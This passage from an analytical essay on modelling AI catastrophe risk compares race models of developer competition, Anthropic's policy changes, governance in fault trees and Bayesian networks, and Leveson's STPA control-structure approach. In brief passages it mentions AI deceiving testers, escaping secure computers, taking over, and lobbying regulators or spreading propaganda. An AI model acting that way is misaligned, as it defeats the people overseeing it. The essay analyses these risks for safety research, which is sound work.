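When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

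In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2. With no information, both choose a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 is 4/3 on average, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A quarter of races have a lead of at least 1 and are safe. In the rest, the chance of disaster averages 5/9, so the overall chance is 5/12, or about 42%.

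More information is more dangerous here because it tells closely matched teams that they are closely matched. The same information makes a one-sided race safer:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 25% | 0% |

Over all possible pairs, the harm outweighs the benefit in this case, but other values of enmity and μ can reverse the order of private and public information. These figures follow from the formulas in the paper:

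| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not when information is private and ability matters a lot. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

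The warning about information depends on two strong assumptions: the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) relaxes both for two competitors. If luck also affects who wins, a small lead is worth less, and competitors have less reason to cut corners for it. The paper finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. It also finds that the risk grows if the loser's system can cause harm too, partly because losers tend to be less careful and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

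### Dividing resources between speed and safety

The working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces abstract safety levels with a budget. Firms race to develop AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

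Their main result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the probability of doom once someone achieves AGI. A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose that equal firms share a fixed industry budget, and that a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. Its AI is safe with probability equal to the fraction of its budget spent on safety, and the firm cares only about winning safely. In equilibrium, two firms each spend 33% of their budgets on speed, three spend 40% and five spend 44%. These percentages are also the chances of disaster. A firm with one equal rival already has a one-in-two chance of winning, while a firm with four has only a one-in-five chance and so has more to gain by speeding up.

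Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, quoted in Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose that being first with a safe AGI is worth 100 to a firm and doom is worth −200 to every firm. If the chance of doom is 20%, achieving AGI is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the winner. If a crowded market raises that chance to 40%, achieving AGI is worth −20. But one of five equal firms can expect 0.6 × 100/5 − 0.4 × 200 = −68 if it races, and −80 if it leaves and the others carry on as before, so it stays. It would do better to leave if its departure reduced the chance of doom to less than 34%. The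 result depends on each firm believing that it can't do much about the danger by itself. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that such a race stops only if firms bear the cost of ruin themselves, and derives how much liability that would require.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the probability of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can put more into both safety and speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a market of ten firms but increase it in a market of two. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

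The result about splitting resources depends on a fixed pool, which suits a shortage of chips or researchers better than a boom in which each new firm brings its own investors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets each lab keep its own computing power regardless of how many labs there are. If total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, two labs devote 11% of their computing power to making AI more capable, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still increased in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. So more competitors still mean more danger without a fixed pool, but perhaps not because each one becomes more reckless.

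### How developers respond to a rule

If safety research became 25% more productive, an analyst using a fault tree would lower the probabilities of the relevant failures and leave the rest unchanged. Gan also calculates how developers react. If labs kept the same pace, the improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. But safer technology gives labs less reason to hold back, so they raise the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. A fault tree based on today's behaviour would therefore overstate the benefit, even if its probabilities were accurate.

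Gan likewise considers a rule that every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%. The labs put the rest into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. A common limit on the pace of research would cut the risk to 6% by stretching the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to change the race little, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

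Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The calculation assumes that labs already race that hard and shows how they would respond to various changes, so its figures aren't forecasts.

There is also no single answer to how much of the risk competition causes. The labs in Gan's model race because they want to win the prize and because each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. The risk is 75% with both causes present and 6% under a common rule. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the risk to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If each lab already took full account of the danger it creates, the risk would be 33%, and removing the contest would lower it to 6%, which is 39% of the total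 reduction. The shares differ because the two causes reinforce each other.

The models differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a convincing commitment to safer, slower development to make rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a little restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps. With Gan's own numbers, a little restraint doesn't change rivals' speed and greater restraint slows them only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

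The models also differ on the effects of information about rivals. Armstrong and colleagues give each team one irreversible choice, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes both that model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' as static games of this kind. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is to race. If it is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks a truce can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge of a rival's progress therefore helps make a truce possible in this model, although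 it provokes a last-minute sprint in one of the others. Gan finds that labs would slow to the common-rule pace if they published every finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead, though real publication would be slower, less complete and visible to foreign rivals.

A regulator who wanted to use these models would have to decide which one resembles the actual industry. The models differ in assumptions that people can investigate, such as how much a short lead is worth and how quickly companies learn what their rivals have built.

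### One probability for every technical failure

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the probability of disaster is 1 − s, whatever the cause. The model doesn't distinguish between an AI deceiving its testers, escaping from a secure computer or pursuing a badly specified goal. ASI-PATH has 30 nodes for failures to give an AI safe goals, and none has a counterpart in this model. Knowing only that s is 0.7, an engineer can't tell whether to improve the tests, the containment or the shutdown procedure.

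Treating safety as one quantity also assumes that effort turns into safety. If two firms spent the same amount on safety, but only one of them on a method that works, the model would still assign them the same chance of disaster. Gan's model represents the technology in slightly more detail, since it separates the danger of having a capable system from the danger of training a more capable one. But it also has only one kind of catastrophe, and "safety knowledge" reduces both dangers in the same proportion.

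Governance is also partly outside these models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging mergers and building trust, which in their model would reduce the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e), but they don't model whether any government would do so. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues go further and consider a public AI project that puts safety before speed, which could be safer itself and encourage private firms to be more cautious. The government then competes in the race, but they assume that it will be cautious.

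### Anthropic's promise to pause

Race models assume that a company will take fewer precautions if its rivals are close. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave nearly the same reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that under the new version, such pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it doesn't lead its competitors. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the condition is that a competitor has already released a comparable or better model.

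PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's new policy as warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning is close to the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

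Anthropic's explanation for weakening its promise is good evidence that at least one company links competition to safety effort in its reasoning, but weaker evidence that competition caused the change. Anthropic also blamed the lack of federal regulation, and a company that wanted to go faster for other reasons could use its rivals as an excuse. A weaker promise also doesn't prove lower safety effort, and the same revision introduced a published safety roadmap and outside review of risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, ahead of its January deadline, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A model with a single safety level can't represent a company that drops one precaution while strengthening others.

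Anthropic's old pledge was also a small test of whether one company's commitment slows its rivals. Anthropic had hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and said in February that this had happened only in part. But Anthropic could rewrite the pledge, which made it a weak commitment, so the result doesn't count heavily against the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed on its own to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other two steps, coordination within the industry and between countries, require others to agree. This division makes sense in a race, because a company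 can admit evaluators without losing much ground but could lose the lead by slowing down alone. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. They include evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A simple race model would not predict this from a company with close rivals, because a delay gives those rivals a chance to win its customers. But the announced pause applies to general release. The promise that Anthropic dropped in February applied to training, which matters more for who develops the most capable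 AI first.

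## The same condition put through each device

The models' results are hard to compare because they concern different catastrophes, dates and kinds of AI. The example of two safeguards, testing and outside review, shows more directly how much the choice of device matters. Governance was weak with probability 0.5, and each safeguard failed with probability 0.5 under weak governance and 0.1 under strong governance. Suppose a reform lowers the chance of weak governance to 0.2 and changes nothing else.

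| How the model includes governance | Both safeguards fail, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance node shared by both safeguards | 0.13 | 0.058 | 55% |
| Separate arrows, with failures assumed independent | 0.09 | 0.032 | 64% |
| An arrow to one safeguard only | 0.09 | 0.054 | 40% |
| A third barrier that may fail | 0.125 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Part of the reasoning behind a conditional chain | 0.13 | None without new estimates | Unknown |
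| A decision node or a fixed assumption | 0.25 or 0.01 | 0.25 or 0.01 | None |

With a shared node, nearly all of the risk before the reform (0.125 of the 0.13) comes from weak governance. The reform removes 60% of that, leaving 0.05. Strong governance becomes more common, so the double failures that happen despite it rise from 0.005 to 0.008. The total therefore falls by 55%.

In the second row, a modeller calculates that each safeguard now fails 18% of the time instead of 30%, then multiplies the two rates. This applies the full 40% reduction to both safeguards, leaving 36% of the original risk. But outside review matters only when testing has failed, and governance is still weak in 56% of those cases after the reform. When testing has failed, review's failure rate falls by only 26%, from 43.3% to 32.2%.

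Assuming independence here overstates the percentage reduction in risk but understates the absolute reduction (0.058 instead of 0.072), because the starting figure of 0.09 was too low. The error in the absolute reduction can go either way, depending on where the reform starts. Moving from certainly weak governance to an even chance of strong governance cuts the risk by 0.12 with a shared node and by 0.16 with independence. Moving from an even chance to certainly strong governance cuts it by 0.12 with a shared node and by 0.08 with independence.

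If the modeller draws only one arrow, the other safeguard still fails 30% of the time, and the reform appears half as effective as it is. MTAIR has this kind of gap because its governing systems can prevent a takeover, but it describes no effect of those systems on loss of control.

The fourth row treats governance as a third barrier, and the modeller estimates the other two on the assumption that governance has already failed. Strong governance then prevents the disaster by itself. The risk is proportional to the chance of weak governance, so it falls by 60% whatever the other numbers are.

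The conditional chain gives the right starting figure, 0.3 × 0.433 = 0.13, but, as with Carlsmith's premises, the analyst has to re-estimate both numbers to find the effect of a reform. Revising only the first, to 0.18, would give 0.078, which is wrong because the second should also change, to 0.322. That value depends on how review performs under each kind of governance. A decision node contains that information, but it represents a choice between weak and strong governance, so the analyst cannot enter a change in the probability of weak governance from 0.5 to 0.2.

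A race model would also include how developers react to the reform. Suppose developers under strong governance relied on the outside reviewers and tested less carefully, so that their own tests failed with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. With a shared node, the risk would then fall by 49%, to 0.066.

### The models side by side

| Model and device | Governance | Competition | Can failures correlate? | Feedback? | Probabilities? | Strongest conclusion |
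|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-PATH: fault tree with decision nodes | Interventions such as review boards | Part of "adversary failure" | Not through a decision already made | No | No | Which safety measures are enough together is a key uncertainty |
| ASI-PATH with numbers: product of conditions | Absent | Absent | No | No | Yes, the authors' own | Even a 0.1 chance of catastrophe could warrant extensive regulation |
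| MTAIR: chance nodes in modules | "Governing systems" that can stop a takeover | A race module and several unconnected variables | Yes, where modules share a node | No | A few illustrations | Catastrophe could come from a takeover or from a world with no winner |
| Carlsmith: chain of premises | Reasons for three premises | Reasons for some of the same premises | Yes, if each estimate allows for earlier premises | Only in the reasoning | Yes | About 5% by 2070, later more than 10% |
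| Meyer: network extracted from Carlsmith | Mostly in the reasoning | Reasoning behind the effect of incentives | Yes | No | Yes, many from a language model | Software can extract such networks in minutes, though imperfectly |
| Pilditch: network built by hand | Reasons for probabilities | Reasons for probabilities | Yes | No | Yes | 1.68% by 2070 |
| Survival stories: four layers | A ban, and part of oversight | A reason to doubt a ban | Yes, if each estimate allows for earlier failures | No | Examples | The risk is probably at least 5% |
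| Bowtie: barriers | Barriers before and after loss of control | A reason for barriers to fail | No | No | Yes | Median of 12.8% for loss of control by 2070 |
| Pathway assessments: one scenario at a time | Mostly a fixed background | Fixed, except in Chin's path to war | Within some scenarios | Rarely | Some exact, some in bands, some none | AI could substantially increase particular attacks |
| Race models: games between developers | Changes to the rules or the number of developers | Calculated from incentives | Usually only one kind of failure | Yes, between developers | Calculated from assumptions | More competitors usually mean more danger |

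None of these models both makes governance a common cause of several failures and gives a probability of catastrophe. ASI-PATH has arrows from review boards to several failures but no numbers. The bowtie model has numbers and several forms of governance, but treats those forms as independent. A common cause and a total probability probably don't appear together because every shared condition increases the number of probabilities a modeller needs, so someone who wants a single total has a good reason not to include governance as one.

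Modelers face a similar trade-off between technical and social detail, with ASI-PATH at the technical extreme and the race models at the social one. They could include both in a larger model, but they would have to find out how a given loss of safety effort affects each technical failure.

Race models are almost the only ones that allow feedback, so a modeller who chooses another device has largely decided to treat competition as an input, or as a reason for some other input.

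The headline probabilities for 2070 range from 1.68% to 12.8%, but the highest is for loss of control and the others are for catastrophe. Even if they were all for the same event, readers could not tell how much of the gap came from different views of AI and how much from different views of governments. Two people who agreed about the technology might publish figures this far apart because only one of them expected a treaty.

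### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would object to nearly every row of the table. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argued that models built from chains of events represent management, organisational structure and safety culture poorly. The links in such a chain are almost always direct, so feedback is hard to include, and the analyst's choice of where the chain begins is arbitrary. She makes similar criticisms of fault trees, bowties and standard probabilistic risk assessment in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026).

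Her best-known example is the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a Union Carbide chemical plant in India released about 40 tons of toxic gas. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes how the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and several monitoring instruments were out of operation at the same time. Demand for the chemical had fallen, the company was under pressure to cut its losses, and the plant had halved its maintenance and operating staff. Managers had turned off the refrigeration to save money. An analyst who treated the equipment failures as independent would have considered the combination practically impossible.

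Bhopal is strong evidence against assuming that safety devices fail independently, but not every diagram in the table requires that assumption. A Bayesian network could represent much of what happened there with one node for financial pressure and an arrow from it to each safety device.

*An STPA Primer* (2013), whose first chapter is by Leveson, also argues that boxes and arrows cannot show indirect causes without losing important information. One of its examples is drunk driving, which causes accidents even though most drunk drivers do not crash on a given journey and many sober ones do. This is a good objection to a chain in which each event must follow from the last, but a weak one to Bayesian networks, where an arrow can represent a cause that only slightly raises a very low probability of an accident.

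Change over time is a more serious problem. The primer cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's observation that organisations under competitive or financial pressure tend to drift towards greater risk. The danger at Bhopal grew through many small cost cuts, without anyone deciding to run a dangerous plant. Success can cause the same drift. A regulator that cuts its inspection budget by a tenth after every year without an accident will have less than half the budget after seven such years, partly because its inspections worked. A Bayesian network can represent this drift only by repeating the variables for each year, and none of the published networks in the table does so for governance. Marais and Leveson propose using system dynamics, a type of simulation designed for feedback.

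Some accidents also happen without any component failing. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands while operators were restarting it. A protection system closed a line to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped gas in the reactor. The plant's designers and operators believed that the chemical they were heating could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Dutch regulators mostly checked that the company had the right written procedures, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. Leveson points out that the safety devices worked as designed until the reactor burst. An analyst who had estimated how often each device fails would have learned little about this explosion.

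### Control structures

Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a plant operator or a government, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It also has a "process model", meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. Accidents happen when the controls do not keep the process within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks. Leveson calls this theory STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and the method for finding hazards with it STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

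Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI. (The lead author, Steve Barrett, is not the Barrett who helped create ASI-PATH.) In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb plots. The analysis has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.
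2. Draw the control structure. Human operators check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent, change which terms trigger a flag, or take it out of service.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. Operators might leave an inadequate agent running, update one that needs no update, withdraw it too late, or put it back into service when it is still unsafe.
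4. Ask why each of these might happen. The operators might depend too much on the agent, miscalculate its error rate, or not foresee that adding one keyword would change its other decisions.

Organisational pressures fit naturally into the fourth step. In their general discussion of causes, Barrett and colleagues include regulation that lags behind AI development and operators who will not shut down a system because they depend on its revenue. They also describe organisations or countries that relax safeguards to gain an advantage over more careful competitors, and others that treat a period without accidents as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

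However, the study analyses only one simple control loop, in which humans operate a system that contains an AI. It leaves out higher levels of management and regulation, except for their influence on which safety limits the operators apply. It therefore does not examine what a regulator can observe or why it might act too late. Although STPA was designed to cover governance, the study treats it mostly as an outside influence, as the pathway assessments do.

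A 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control*, sketches those higher levels. The essay, by someone who had modelled loss of control at the UK's AI Security Institute, places company leadership above the AI's developers and operators, and regulators, courts, insurers and the public above the company. AI systems could act on every level, for example by lobbying regulators or spreading propaganda. Automating AI research could also weaken oversight without any hostile act by an AI, because a company with fewer researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers. Even the race models, in which developers influence one another, leave out feedback from the AI to its regulators. The essay describes these feedback loops but doesn't analyse any of them in detail.

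### No probabilities

A control-structure analysis does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. The tables by Barrett and colleagues have columns for the hazard, the control action, the type of cause and the relevant characteristics of the AI, but none for probability. A government could use such a table to find gaps in its oversight, but not to work out how much closing a gap would reduce the risk or whether the total risk was high enough to justify a pause. Barrett and colleagues say they do not address whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems.

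Leveson regards the lack of probabilities as a strength. Her 2026 paper defines risk by how well the controls can enforce safety limits, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. The book describes an Air Force system with a main relief valve and a backup. Analysts had correctly calculated that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but the indicator light showed only that the main valve had received power, not that it had opened. When the main valve stayed shut, the operator saw the light and did not use the backup, and the system exploded. Leveson argues that if the analysts had known about the wiring error, they should have corrected it instead of giving it a probability.

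STPA leaves out probabilities, which works well for a wiring error that an engineer can fix in an afternoon. Weak governance and competition between countries are harder to fix. Governments have limited money and political support, so they have to choose which weaknesses to work on first. Officials who rely on STPA alone will judge informally which ones matter most.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems that other methods miss. Leveson cites a fertiliser plant where an expert team using HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation, recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team, unaware of the fire, then applied STPA to the same plant, and Leveson presents the comparison as favouring STPA. But the comparison covers only one plant and tests STPA against HAZOP rather than a fault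 tree. It also concerns finding hazards, so it provides little evidence about whether estimating their probabilities is worthwhile. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other method, and they consider it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI much more capable than today's.

Analysts could combine the two approaches by using STPA to find ways oversight might fail, then adding the most important ones to a Bayesian network and estimating their probabilities. They would still lose some of the feedback, but they would be less likely to leave out a dependency.

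### Whether anyone can estimate "governance"

A modeller who accepts everything above might still leave governance out because nobody can say how likely "weak governance" is, which is a better reason than convenience. An expert can estimate the chance that a particular legislature will pass a particular bill by 2028, and anyone can later check whether it passed. Nobody can check "governance is weak" in the same way, because it could refer to missing laws, an incompetent regulator or a lack of treaties.

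In the example of the two safeguards, this can more than double the estimated risk. Suppose one expert calls governance weak only if nobody has the power to stop a dangerous release, and gives this a probability of 0.2. Another calls it weak if there is any serious gap in the law, and says 0.8. The experts may disagree only about what "weak" means, but an analyst who averages their answers gets 0.5, and so a 0.13 chance that both safeguards fail. If the failure rates of 0.5 and 0.1 came from the first expert, they apply to that expert's definition, and the correct figure is 0.058.

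Earlier attempts to include management in fault trees ran into a similar difficulty. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the Management Oversight Risk Tree, a 1970s technique that ended up as a checklist of hundreds of questions. One is whether top executives showed concern for safety through "vigorous, visible personal action". Leveson thinks such a checklist can be very useful, but says it is practical only because its questions are so general, which also limits its value. She says that analysts who need a probability for a factor like safety culture either omit the factor or invent a number.

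Omitting governance from a model hides the vague estimate of it without removing it. An expert who says that testing will fail 30% of the time must have some idea of how closely anyone will supervise the developers. If "weak governance" is too vague for experts to estimate, then their estimates for testing depend on something equally vague, and the analyst has lost the chance to ask what they meant.

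A better response is to replace "governance" with narrower conditions. The 2026 essay suggests asking whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act. For an AI regulator, a modeller might turn these into four questions:

- Do outside testers have access to new systems before release?
- Does the regulator employ enough people who can interpret the tests?
- Can it reach a decision before the planned release date?
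- Does it have the legal power to stop the release?

Experts could estimate the answers for a given country and year, and observers could later check most of them. But a safeguard that depends on four yes-or-no conditions needs 16 probabilities, so the two safeguards need 32. The conditions would also be correlated, since a government that takes AI seriously is more likely to provide both the staff and the legal powers. The modeller might then want to add a node for political will, which is about as vague as governance.

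A modeller without a good estimate of the probability of weak governance can still show how the result depends on that probability. In the example, the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.01 + 0.24w, where w is the probability of weak governance. If w is known only to be between 0.2 and 0.8, the risk is between 0.058 and 0.202. The modeller still needs a clear definition of weak governance, because the failure rates depend on it.

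Leaving governance out of a model does little harm if governance has little effect on the safeguards. If each safeguard failed with probability 0.32 under weak governance and 0.28 under strong governance, the reform would reduce the chance of a double failure by only 8%. A modeller who believes this about AI has a good reason to leave governance out, but supporting that belief requires estimating how the safeguards would perform under each kind of governance.
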